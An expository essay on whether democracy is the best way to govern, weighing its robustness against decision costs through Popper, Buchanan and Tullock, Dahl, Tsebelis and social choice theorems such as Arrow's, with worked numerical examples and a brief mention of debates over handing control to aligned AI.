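# Is democracy the best way to govern? Its robustness, its costs, and the government of advanced AI

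## What the question asks: effectiveness, efficiency and robustness

Democracy is a way of making binding group decisions in which the members have equal standing at an essential stage, usually the vote. Philosophers have argued over its merits since Plato, who held that governing takes expertise and that most people lack it. Modern defenders often concede that votes take time, that voters know little about many of the matters they decide, and that majorities make mistakes. One defence consistent with these concessions appeals to caution. It holds that nobody can reliably tell who would govern well, that a bad ruler can do enormous harm, and that spreading power equally limits that harm. On this view, the dispute is over whether that protection is worth the delays and missed opportunities of democratic government.

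### The terms

The definition of democracy given above follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, a survey of the philosophical literature, and is deliberately broad. It covers families, clubs and firms as well as states, and direct votes on laws as well as the election of representatives. The equality may be minimal, such as one vote per adult for a member of parliament, or it may extend to the discussion and coalition-building before the vote. The definition does not imply that democracy is desirable, so someone who accepts the definition can still think that an army should not be run democratically.

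The philosopher Karl Popper (1988) used "democracy" more narrowly in *From the archives*, an article first printed in The Economist. He argued that governments, not the people, rule in every state, and that a state is democratic when a majority can dismiss its government without bloodshed. A state that passes this test will normally fit the broader definition too, since citizens have equal votes when they decide whether to dismiss the government. But a village assembly that votes on every question itself fits only the broader definition, because it has no government to dismiss.

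Democratisation means giving the people affected by some kind of decision more equal power over it, whether in a state, a company or a technology. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that people who work on AI often use the word more loosely, to mean only that a system is open and easy to obtain. A firm that gives its software away widens access to it, but its users still have no vote on what the firm builds next.

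Effectiveness is how far a way of governing achieves the results it should. Evaluators of foreign aid use the word similarly. Under the *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), they assess how far a project reached its objectives, give more weight to the important ones, and look at how results differ between groups. Governments are harder to judge in one respect, because a project starts with a list of objectives, whereas citizens disagree about what their government is for, and settling that disagreement is part of the government's work.

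Efficiency is how much a way of governing achieves relative to the time and effort it takes and the benefits given up for it. The National Democratic Institute's handout *DAC Criteria for Evaluations* describes it as outputs in relation to inputs, and adds that judging it generally requires comparing several ways of getting the same output. Efficiency also includes speed in the OECD's definition, which refers to delivering results "in an economic and timely way" and is reproduced in *Efficiency*, a glossary entry from the disability charity CBM. Robustness is performing tolerably across a wide range of conditions, including when people make mistakes or abuse power.

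A hypothetical block of flats shows how these three qualities differ. Its owners elect a committee of seven to look after the building. The committee needs three meetings and two months to approve a new boiler that the sole manager of the block next door would order in an afternoon, and over twenty years it has missed several bargains. But it has never emptied the repair fund, because any member with a foolish or crooked scheme has had to win over at least three others. The committee is effective if the roof is sound and the flats are warm. It is less efficient than a good manager, who gets the same result in much less time. It is more robust because it can survive a treasurer who turns out to be a thief, while the block next door may not survive a manager who does.

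Slowness and robustness often come from the same procedure, but they are different properties. A committee too cautious to agree on anything will avoid reckless spending, but it will also fail to repair a rotting roof. A committee that takes two months to decide can't protect anyone during a fire.

Economists often mean something else by efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. This test does not measure the time or money spent per result, or how benefits are shared. An outcome in which a dictator owns everything can be Pareto efficient, because giving anything to a subject would leave the dictator with less. The distinction matters because the economist Donald Wittman has denied that democratic politics is inefficient. As Boudreaux summarises his view, political competition works much like private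 markets, and observers see waste in it only because they overlook real constraints and the variety of things people want. Boudreaux accepts part of this argument and rejects another part. Even if Wittman were entirely right, a legislature could be Pareto efficient and still take two years to pass a law that a decree would settle in a day, provided that switching to decrees would make somebody worse off. Wittman's conclusion, if it is about Pareto efficiency, would therefore not answer the complaint that democracy is slow, which is about the time spent per result.

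### What democracy has to beat

Whether democracy is the best way to govern depends on the alternatives. The oldest is a single ruler. In *The Limits of Democracy*, the economist Schansberg (2021) repeats the familiar thought that a benevolent and knowledgeable dictator would be ideal but is hard to find. He treats democracy's strengths as relative and dependent on the people governed, the people governing and the institutions around them. Others would give power to the knowledgeable as a class, which is called epistocracy. A more recent alternative is rule by AI systems. Handoverism is the view that putting aligned AI systems (systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend) in positions of control may serve human interests well. The blogger Scott Alexander finds this view plausible in *Against Against Handover*, and the blogger Zvi opposes it in *Being Against Handoverism*.

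Choosing a policy or ruler by lottery gives everyone an equal chance and takes almost no resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund therefore requires democratic decisions to be better than random, since otherwise a fair coin toss would do. The requirement is modest, but it shows that equal treatment alone cannot explain why people bother with elections. A lottery also offers no protection against a terrible option if someone has entered one.

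Winston Churchill defended democracy as the worst form of government except for all the others that people have tried. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that the comparison should include untried systems, and that one can easily imagine an autocracy that would probably outperform democracy. This is logically right, but imagining such an autocracy also means imagining its ruler. Anyone who may assume a ruler who is wise and stays wise may equally assume well-informed and public-spirited voters, and comparing these two ideals reveals little about how either system would work with real people. An untried system is worth considering when its advocates can explain how it would choose its rulers and what would happen if it chose badly.

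### The argument in five premises

The case from caution can be set out as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably tell in advance who will rule well, or what people will want.
2. Under such ignorance, very bad results deserve heavy weight.
3. Equal power limits very bad results.
4. Equal power costs time and effort, and gives up some of the best results.
5. The protection is worth the cost.

Popper thought that political philosophers from Plato to Marx had been wrong to ask who should rule. He wanted to ask instead how to avoid situations in which a bad ruler causes too much harm. He wrote of "bad or incompetent rulers" in his 1945 book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*), so his argument covers honest blunders as well as tyranny. He did not hold that the majority of voters is always right, or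 even usually right.

The first premise combines ignorance about rulers with ignorance about the governed. Popper recalls that Athenians knew a popular leader might gain tyrannical powers by popular vote, and that they could banish a man as a precaution, without trying him or regarding him as guilty. They had no test for future tyrants, so they acted on suspicion. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need ordinary people to tell them where the troubles lie. A ruler who does not have to consult anyone may never find out. The premise fails where a group can test competence beforehand and agrees on the aim, which is why patients do not vote on how a surgeon should operate.

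The second premise, that bad results should weigh heavily, is a rule for choosing without knowing what the results will be. It matters only where results can be very bad. Friends who let one person pick the restaurant risk only a poor dinner, but a population that lets one person command the army and the courts risks far worse and may not get another chance to choose.

The third premise leaves it unclear what protects people from bad government. Popper thought it was the voters' power to remove a government, which forces it to stop doing harm or at least limits the harm to the time before the next election. Equality of power is a broader idea, and a system can have more of it while making governments harder to remove. Proportional representation, for example, seems more equal because it gives parties seats in line with their votes. Popper opposed it because it tends to produce coalitions,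 in which a leader whom the voters have just punished may stay in office with the help of a small party. If he was right, increasing one kind of equality can weaken the voters' power to remove a government. A general appeal to equality is therefore not enough to support the third premise, which needs evidence about particular institutions.

An old comparison illustrates the trade in the fourth premise. Emerson, the American essayist, credited the politician Fisher Ames with comparing a monarchy to a merchant ship, which sails well until it strikes a rock and sinks, and a republic to a raft, which never sinks but keeps its passengers' feet in the water. (The attribution is doubtful. According to WIST, a collection of quotations, the line is often traced to a 1795 speech in Congress but does not appear in the records of Ames's speeches.) Not everyone accepts that democracy is less efficient.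 *Cognitive Democracy* (2012), a draft paper published on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that democracies will on average solve complex collective problems a lot better than markets or hierarchies do. If that is correct, the fourth premise overstates what democracy gives up, and the conclusion is easier to reach. The cautious argument is meant to succeed even if the critics are right about that loss.

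### How good a ruler has to be

The fifth premise is a claim about quantities, and an invented example shows which quantities matter. Suppose that a single ruler yields a benefit of 10 to the community if good and a loss of 30 if bad. A democracy yields a middling 3, less a cost of 1 for all the meetings and delay, which leaves 2. Let *p* be the chance that the single ruler is good. On average the single ruler then yields

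10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30,

and this exceeds 2 only if *p* is greater than 0.8. People should prefer the single ruler, going by averages, only if they are more than 80 per cent sure of getting a good one.

If a bad ruler is instead worth −300 and the other figures stay the same, the average becomes 310*p* − 300, and *p* must exceed 302/310, or about 97.4 per cent. Few methods of choosing a ruler could be that reliable. Other changes to the figures move the threshold as follows.

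| Assumptions | Chance of a good ruler must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original example (bad ruler costs 30) | 80% |
| Bad ruler costs 300 | 97.4% |
| Bad ruler costs 30, democracy has no decision costs | 82.5% |
| Bad ruler costs 30, good ruler yields 20 | 64% |
| Subjects can remove a bad ruler early, so the loss is 10 | 60% |
| Bad ruler costs 30, democracy also loses 30 one time in ten | about 72% |

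Decision costs (meetings and delay) have little effect on the threshold here. Removing them entirely shifts it by two and a half points, or by about a third of a point when the loss from a bad ruler is 300. The size of the possible loss matters far more. The row on early removal supports Popper's emphasis, since a single ruler is a much better choice when the subjects can easily remove that ruler.

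In all these figures, a loss of 30 counts exactly three times as much as a gain of 10. Someone who thinks the second premise calls for extra caution would give losses more weight. Doubling that weight in the original example raises the threshold from 80 to about 89 per cent.

The most doubtful assumption is that a democracy reliably delivers its 3. Voters can elect a disastrous government, and Popper acknowledged that people have voted dictatorships into power. The last row of the table allows for this. If the disaster means a loss of 300 under either system and a democracy suffers it one time in ten, the threshold is about 88 per cent. As the disaster grows, the threshold approaches 90 per cent, and ordinary gains and decision costs matter less and less. The comparison then depends almost entirely on which system produces the disaster less often, which cannot be settled by arithmetic.

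The example covers only one ruler, but rulers age, change and die, and others succeed them. If each new ruler has an independent 90 per cent chance of being good, the chance that ten in a row are all good is only about 35 per cent, which matters a great deal if one bad reign can do permanent damage. The overall figure also leaves out how benefits are distributed. A democracy that yields 3 overall may yield far less than zero to a minority that loses every vote. A real population also has to estimate *p*, often from what the would-be ruler tells it, so a claim to have passed the threshold deserves some suspicion.

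According to all five premises, democracy is valuable for its results. Instrumentalism is the view that a way of governing is justified only by its results. Its opponents hold that an equal say is also valuable in itself, for instance because it treats people as equals when they disagree. They could accept every figure in the table and still reject a single ruler who had a 99 per cent chance of being good.

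## The cost of reaching agreement

In the example of the single ruler, democracy had a fixed cost of 1 for its meetings and delay. Real groups can partly choose this cost, because it depends largely on how many people must agree before the group acts. A club that lets any two members spend its money will decide quickly and often foolishly, while a club that needs every member's signature will rarely buy anything. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modelled this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

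### The model

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a prospective member choosing a group's voting rule. External costs are the losses this person expects from decisions made without their consent. Decision costs are the time, effort and delay of reaching a collective decision. Both depend on how many members must agree.

External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises. At one extreme, any single member can commit the whole group. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a town uses property taxes to repair a street whenever any resident asks. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a smooth street against a small part of the bill, so residents order far too many repairs and pay for one another's. If two residents must agree on each order, fewer orders go against a given taxpayer's wishes, and if three must agree, fewer still. External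 costs reach zero only at unanimity, because nobody will consent to a loss.

A proposal can win unanimous support even if it doesn't benefit every member directly, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's next chapter, gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. The residents could agree to pay a tax that covers the cost of a filter. If the smoke does more harm than the filter costs, some payment would leave both the residents and the factory's owners better off.

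Decision costs rise with the number who must agree, slowly at first and then steeply. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, explains why. When any 51 members out of 100 can decide, a member who demands too much for a vote gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. When all 100 must agree, the others can't replace a stubborn member, so each member can hold out for the whole gain. For the same reason, a group of 51 who must all agree will find it harder to decide than a group of 100 in which any 51 can decide. Effort spent bluffing and haggling is wasted from the group's point of view, since one member's winnings come out of another's share. Buchanan and Tullock also count good bargains that never happen as a decision cost, and they think the total might approach infinity in a large group.

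The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs.

### An example with numbers

Let *x* be the share of the group that must agree. Suppose that external costs are 100(1 − *x*)² and decision costs are 25/(1 − *x*), so that the total is

100(1 − *x*)² + 25/(1 − *x*).

As *x* approaches 1, the external costs shrink to nothing and the decision costs grow without limit. The total is lowest where a slightly larger *x* saves exactly as much in external costs as it adds in decision costs, which means

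200(1 − *x*) = 25/(1 − *x*)².

This gives (1 − *x*)³ = 1/8, so the best share is one half. If the external costs are eight times as high, (1 − *x*)³ is 1/64 and the best share is three quarters.

| Share who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total with external costs eight times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56 | 33 | 90 | 483 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | **75** | 250 |
| 75% | 6 | 100 | 106 | **150** |
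| 90% | 1 | 250 | 251 | 258 |
| 99% | almost 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

If external costs were a thousand times as high, the best share would rise to 95 per cent. A group should therefore demand wider agreement when a decision could do great harm. In this example it should never demand unanimity, because winning over the last few holdouts would add more to decision costs than it would take off external costs. Only the ratio between the two kinds of cost affects the best share. Cutting decision costs to an eighth also raises it to three quarters, so a group that finds an easier way to reach agreement has reason to require wider agreement.

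The figures in the example happen to make one half the best share. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in their model that singles out majority rule. They thought 51 per cent hardly better than 49, and in the example both cost 75.03. A practical reason not to go below half is that two separate groups could then adopt contradictory decisions.

### Different rules for different decisions

Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different matters, because the possible losses vary. They see this as the reason for having a constitution. They would require near-unanimity for decisions that change people's basic rights or take their property, where a person could lose a great deal. Some American towns did this for planning permission. Owners of a fifth of the neighbouring property could block an exception to the land-use rules, so four fifths had to accept it, at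 least tacitly. Requiring even slightly less than unanimity weakens holdouts, because an owner who refuses a fair offer may not find enough others to object.

Buchanan and Tullock expect people to choose less demanding rules for schools, police, fire safety and mosquito control, because the possible losses are smaller and leaving everyone to act alone has costs too. The costs of acting alone also determine whether the group should decide the matter collectively at all. Suppose that, in the original example, purely private action would cost a person 100. Collective decision is then an improvement only if the share of the group that must agree is between about 16 and 73 per cent. Below that range other people's decisions do too much damage, and above it bargaining uses up the benefit. Whether the state should run the water supply therefore depends partly on how the state would make decisions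 about water.

A group can also reduce external costs without requiring more votes. If a law must treat everyone alike, a majority cannot easily make a few people bear the cost, and if users pay for a service, they have less reason to vote for too much of it. With either rule, a group can decide with fewer votes without raising the risk of external costs.

### Why dictatorship is a separate case

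At the lowest end of the scale, one person's agreement is enough. Buchanan and Tullock insist that this rule differs from dictatorship. In the town with the streets, it lets any resident give orders, whereas a dictatorship gives that power to one named person and denies it to the rest. A single roads commissioner would order fewer pointless repairs than the residents would, so most taxpayers would be better off. The commissioner would bear no external costs. The model's cost curves describe rules under which nobody knows in advance who will be in the deciding group, so they cannot show how much harm a particular ruler would do.

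Dictatorship has the lowest decision costs of any rule, and Buchanan and Tullock accept that this is what is true in the claim that dictatorships are efficient. They also say that if people could easily identify the common good and acted for its sake, there would be little justification for the slow institutions of modern democracy beyond periodic elections. Their defence of those institutions assumes that people have different interests and pursue their own. The first premise of the cautious argument likewise rules out a common good that is easy to identify.

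### Inaction as a source of harm

In the model, external costs vanish at unanimity, but this is true only of losses that the group's own decisions cause. A person who breathes factory smoke because one shareholder vetoed the filter also suffers a loss without consenting to it. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, made this kind of objection in *Political Argument* (1965), and Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argued that nobody can avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others. A government always has some policy on a question, even if the policy is to leave things alone. Rae remarks that unanimity would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed somebody else's sick child. When one person wants a factory closed and another wants it open, one of them will have to live with a result they reject, whatever the voting rule.

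Buchanan and Tullock have a partial answer, because they count missed bargains among the decision costs, so the total does include the residents' loss from the smoke. But they treat unanimity as the ideal and majority rule as only a "practical expedient" that decision costs make necessary, and this ranking depends on leaving the harms of inaction out of the external costs. If blocked decisions can hurt people as badly as adopted ones, the example needs an additional cost of 100*x*² for harmful situations that the group fails to change because too many people can block a change. Even with no decision costs, the total is then 100(1 − *x*)² + 100*x*², which is lowest when *x* is one half, so unanimity is no longer the ideal.

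Compensation does not remove the difficulty, since the starting point determines who pays whom. The residents pay for the factory's smoke filter because the factory is already free to pollute. If they had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them for permission to pollute. In *The Range and Extent of Collective Action*, Buchanan and Tullock concede that the unanimity test fails for transfers from one group to another. They write that unanimity would produce less redistribution than people choosing the rules beforehand would want, and that majority rule would produce more.

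Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, distinguish two forms of the complaint: that the rule treats the options unequally, and that it treats people unequally. Suppose five people vote under a two-thirds rule, and three want a change while two do not. The change fails. If everyone switches sides, it fails again, because only two people now want it. The existing arrangement survives both times, and the people who happen to like it have more power than the rest. Munger and Vanberg reply that anyone who objects to this needs a standard other than agreement for judging which arrangements are legitimate.

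That reply is serious in an argument about legitimacy, since people disagree about such standards too. It is less useful to someone who wants to avoid disasters, because a famine is a disaster whether or not anybody voted for it. Some people who want less government make the complaint too. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist whose criticism appears in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, thought that the unanimity rule only seemed libertarian and in effect supported the status quo.

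Outsiders can also exploit a veto. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton, who in 1787 imagined a country that needed peace while its ally wanted the war to continue. If peace required more than a majority, the ally could block it more easily because it would have to buy fewer votes.

### Which side people expect to be on

Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choosing a rule do not know whether they will usually win or lose under it. Someone who expects to be in the majority sometimes and the minority at other times has a selfish reason to choose a rule that works well for everybody. Munger and Vanberg report that Buchanan thought people in real situations could be close to this uncertain, especially when they expect a rule to last a long time.

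The assumption fails where the same people always vote together. If 70 per cent of a group form a permanent bloc against the other 30, raising the required share from 50 to 60 or even 70 per cent does not protect the minority, because the bloc can still act alone. Once the required share exceeds 70 per cent, the minority can block any decision, and members of the bloc have no selfish reason to grant it that power. The two sides will therefore disagree about the voting rule, and the prospect that it will last for generations makes the disagreement worse.

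Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their account has little relevance for a society with sharp class, racial or religious divisions and a dominant coalition, although they think some movement between groups is enough to make it relevant again. In such divided societies, both kinds of cost are high because people fear one another's decisions and also find it hard to agree. Buchanan and Tullock advise these societies to decide fewer matters collectively. That may keep the peace, but it also leaves the dominant group with whatever advantages it already has.

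### The cost of taking part

Even without bargaining, a group needs time to hear its members. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed three criteria for judging how a group should decide: whether decisions match what a member wants (personal choice), whether people with the necessary knowledge make them (competence), and whether they are worth the time and attention they take (economy). These criteria often conflict. For example, a passenger who wants to reach port safely will leave the steering to a pilot, and someone with many interests may prefer a tolerable decision made by others to a slightly better one that takes up every evening.

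In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) illustrates the cost by calculating how long a meeting lasts if everyone speaks. At ten minutes each, a committee of ten needs an hour and forty minutes, and a village assembly of a hundred needs about two eight-hour days. An assembly of 10,000, which some Greek theorists considered roughly the right size for a city-state, needs about 208 eight-hour days, or 625 if each person speaks for half an hour. The citizens' total time grows even faster than the length of the meeting, because everyone else has to listen. If all 10,000 attend for the full 208 days, they spend more than two million working days on one question.

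Dahl did not assume that everyone wants to speak. He drew on a study of Vermont town meetings between 1970 and 1994, in towns with fewer than 4,500 residents. On average, attendance peaked at 139 people, about 19 per cent of the town's eligible voters, and 45 of them, about 7 per cent of eligible voters, spoke at least once. The meetings lasted almost four hours, which gave each speaker about five minutes. *Participation by Meeting Size* uses figures from the same line of research, covering 1,433 meetings up to 1998, and shows that a smaller share of those present spoke at larger meetings. Dahl notes that low attendance is not always a failure, since people stay at home when the business is trivial and turn out when it is controversial. But an assembly in which a few dozen people talk and the rest listen already has something like unelected representatives.

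*Why Millions Can Deliberate*, an essay on public deliberation, argues that the real limit is how modern societies organise time, not the number of people, because these societies have made politics an after-hours activity. Paid leave would let more citizens attend, but it would not reduce the time needed for everyone to speak. Splitting 10,000 people into a thousand groups of ten would let every group finish in an hour and forty minutes, at ten minutes per speaker, but someone would then have to reconcile a thousand conclusions.

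Buchanan and Tullock grant that people who enjoy political discussion should count the time spent on it as a smaller loss, and so can reasonably adopt rules that require more agreement. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in even the smallest public function was useful. If so, some of the hours in the calculation are a benefit.

### Representation as a saving

Electing representatives greatly reduces the time citizens spend reaching agreement. If the 10,000 citizens elect 50 representatives and each speaks for ten minutes, the speeches take about one working day, and only 50 people have to attend. Dahl points out that representation began under monarchs, who used it to obtain money, mainly for wars. Democratic reformers later took it over by widening the vote.

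Representation saves time by letting most citizens stay silent, but limited time also restricts their contact with the people they elect. A representative who gave ten minutes to each of 10,000 constituents would need 208 days. When Dahl wrote, members of the United States House of Representatives had on average more than 400,000 adult citizens in their districts and would have needed over twenty years. Representatives therefore decide many things without knowing what most of their constituents think. They also pass much of their power to officials and judges, and much policy results from bargaining among these elites. Dahl calls this the dark side of representation, though he adds that elections keep the elites from becoming despots. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, representation lowers decision costs but may raise external costs, since a representative can agree to something the voters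 would have refused.

Dahl's 1994 article *A Democratic Dilemma* describes the wider problem. Citizens can participate more in a small political unit, but a large one can often deal more effectively with the problems that matter most to them. Venice governed itself for centuries and then fell to Napoleon in 1797 without resisting. A village can discuss its air pollution thoroughly but can do nothing about a power station fifty miles away. Dahl thought the European Union showed how much influence citizens could lose when decisions moved to a larger body, because bargaining among political and bureaucratic elites settled most of its crucial decisions despite its elected parliament.

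Buchanan and Tullock reach a related rule, that a political unit should grow as long as the harm outsiders do to it exceeds the extra decision costs of including them. They therefore favour the smallest unit that covers most of the people an activity affects. Small units have a further advantage if people can move between them, because residents can leave when a bad local decision harms them more than moving would. Dahl's dilemma remains for problems such as war and epidemics, where even the smallest adequate unit is very large.

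### Delay and the power to block

The harm caused by delay depends on the problem as well as on the voting rule. A town that takes a year to choose a new park bench loses little, but an infection that doubles every three days grows 128-fold during a three-week debate. Fast-moving technologies such as AI also change while legislators debate how to regulate them, though more slowly than such an infection spreads.

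The political scientist George Tsebelis explained much of this delay in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, such as a president, a second chamber or a party that a coalition needs to survive. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change, or at least no easier, as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart.

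Predicting deadlock requires knowing how far apart the veto players' preferences are, as well as how many players can block a law. Suppose two veto players must agree on a tax rate on a scale from 0 to 10. One's ideal rate is 2, the other's is 6, and each prefers rates closer to its ideal. If the present rate is 4, one of them will block any change. If the present rate is 9, both will accept a cut to anywhere between 3 and 9. Adding a third player whose ideal is 4 makes no difference, because it would accept all those cuts too. Adding one whose ideal is 8 instead rules out most of them, because it will accept nothing below 7. In research on labour laws in Western Europe, Tsebelis found that coalitions of parties with distant views passed fewer significant laws.

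Many veto players make it as hard to abolish a harmful subsidy as to abolish a free press, so whether they are good depends on the policy already in force. The cautious argument favors them most where the existing situation is tolerable and likely to stay that way.

### Emergency powers

Some republics have tried to keep their slow procedures for ordinary times and suspend them in a crisis. The Roman Republic did this with the dictatorship. A consul, normally at the Senate's request, named a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war, and the dictator had to step down when the task was done or after six months at most. Machiavelli admired the arrangement in his *Discourses on Livy*, arguing that a republic without such an office must either perish by keeping to its procedures or break them to survive, which sets a bad precedent.

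The danger is that a temporary ruler will stay in power. After winning a civil war, Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, although he later resigned. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. In Germany, the Weimar constitution let the president suspend civil liberties in an emergency. President Hindenburg did so by decree in February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, and Hitler's government kept the decree in force until 1945.

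Later designs are meant to make an emergency easy to declare and hard to prolong. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting a simple majority of the legislature sustain an emergency for a couple of months, with each extension after that needing more votes, rising from 60 to 70 and then 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule. The first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and later ones need 60 per cent. These rules make the difficulty of reaching agreement a safeguard, because the special powers lapse unless enough legislators vote to extend them. The rules work only if the army and the police still obey the legislature when the powers run out.

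## What is lost when preferences are counted

Even if instant, effortless voting eliminated decision costs, a group would still have to turn its members' preferences into a single choice. Majorities can contradict one another even when each person's preferences are consistent, and a ballot rarely shows how much the voter cares.

### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem of contradictory majorities in 1785. In its simplest form, three voters rank three options.

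| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

Ann and Cal prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other option.

Whoever sets the agenda can exploit this. Suppose the group votes on two options at a time and the loser drops out. A chair who wants C starts with A against B, so that A wins and then loses to C. A chair who wants A starts with B against C, and one who wants B starts with A against C.

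If all rankings were equally likely, three voters ranking three options would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 per cent. For a very large electorate the figure is about 8.8 per cent, and it rises with the number of options.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) whether a cleverer rule could avoid such trouble. A rule in his sense takes everybody's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group, which may contain ties but not cycles. In the form now usual, he wanted it to meet four conditions:

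- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least two people and three options. Every rule therefore fails for some combination of rankings, though not necessarily in every election.

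Comparing the options by majority vote gives no winner when the majorities form a cycle. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates the third condition. With three options, it gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for C. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two. C's presence therefore changes the winner from A to B, although every voter ranks C below B.

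Borda's defenders can reply that C's position is informative, because the two voters who rank C between B and A may well care more about the difference between B and A than the three who rank B and A next to each other. Arrow's third condition excludes this evidence. Amartya Sen later showed that adding up everybody's welfare satisfies conditions like Arrow's, provided someone can measure welfare and compare it between people, so much of the difficulty comes from how little information rankings contain.

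### Voting strategically

In the same election, A's supporters can also gain by lying about their preferences. If one of them ranks B last, A ties B at 6 points, and if two do, A wins by 6 to 5. But lying can backfire. If all three rank B last and B's two supporters respond by putting C first, C wins with 7 points, although all five voters prefer B to C.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that other voting rules share this weakness with the Borda count. Their theorem covers rules that always choose one winner, without using chance, and let at least three options win. Any such rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. People misreport in this way when they abandon a minor candidate for the less bad of the two front-runners. How much this matters in practice depends on how well voters can predict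 one another's votes.

Dictatorship is an exception to both results. The group's ranking is the dictator's, so it contains no cycles, agrees with any unanimous preference and orders any two options without regard to a third. The dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else can change the outcome by lying. But dictatorship achieves this only by ignoring everyone else. A ruler who wanted to take account of the subjects' rankings would face Arrow's problem again, because the theorem covers any way of combining rankings, including one used by an official.

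Another solution is a random dictatorship, in which officials draw one ballot at random and its first choice wins. Each voter has an equal chance of deciding the result and no reason to lie. But an option that 1 per cent of voters rank first and the other 99 per cent detest still wins one time in a hundred.

### Whether there is a popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker concluded from these theorems that there is no popular will for elections to express. The five voters choose A by majority and B by the Borda count, and both rules are defensible, so he saw no basis for calling either result what the voters really want. In a cycle, the winner may depend on the order of the votes. If people vote strategically, observers can't tell from the ballots whether there was a cycle. Riker thought elections could still let voters remove officials,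 though he accepted that this veto might work erratically or even perversely.

This is close to Popper's position, and the cautious argument can still hold, since it requires voters to get rid of bad governments, not to express a common will. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected in 1986 that Riker's argument rules out even this limited role for elections. If election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of an official, and an official who may lose office at random has little reason to govern well. The objection is weaker when voters face only two options, such as keeping a government or replacing it with one known rival, because two options can't form a cycle. It is stronger in contests with many parties.

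Gerry Mackie replied to Riker in *Democracy Defended* (2003), mainly by disputing the facts. He re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had presented as cycles, several from American politics, and concluded that they were wrong about nearly all of them. He also argued that reasonable voting rules usually choose the same winner when people's preferences are fairly similar, as they normally are. If he is right, arbitrary results are possible but unusual. That would remove the main reason for thinking that a popular will never exists, though it would not prove that one exists on every question.

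### How often cycles occur

Researchers can look for cycles wherever voters have ranked the options or surveys show how they would have ranked them. In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), Adrian van Deemen reviewed 37 such studies covering 265 elections and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4 per cent. This is probably an overestimate, since studies that find a cycle are more likely to be published. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from 84 ranked-ballot elections and found cycles in only about 0.7 per cent of the contests.

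Cycles occur in public elections. In the 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, Resnick to Manigo, and Manigo to Hutchinson. The count eliminated the candidate with the fewest votes first, so the winner depended on who came last. Officials initially declared Resnick the winner because their software mishandled ballots that left the first choice blank. The corrected count eliminated Manigo instead of Hutchinson, and Hutchinson won.

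One reason for the low figures is that people often judge options along a common scale, such as left to right. If each voter prefers the options nearer to their own position, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option, so no cycle can arise at the top. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin have also proved that majority rule works well for a wider range of preferences than rival rules do.

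Counts of cycles in elections between candidates may still understate the problem, because some decisions, such as how to divide money, are especially prone to cycles. Suppose three people divide £100 by majority vote and each wants as much as possible. Whatever the division, some pair can vote to split the third person's share between themselves, leaving both better off, so every proposal loses to another. Governments divide money all the time, and their decisions hold mainly because procedures limit who may make the next proposal.

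### Distortion

Majority rule can lose a great deal even without a cycle. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B and value them as follows.

| Voters | Value of A to each | Value of B to each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for all 100 | 26.01 | 73.99 |

A wins by 51 votes to 49, although B would produce about 2.8 times as much total welfare. The majority hardly cares, but each of its votes counts as much as the vote of someone who cares a great deal.

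A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total welfare to that of the option the rule picks. When there are two options and each voter's values add up to 1, majority rule has a distortion of 3, so the example is close to the worst case. Without a restriction like this on voters' values, distortion has no upper limit. If the 51 voters valued A at only 0.01 and B at 0, B's total would be 96 times A's.

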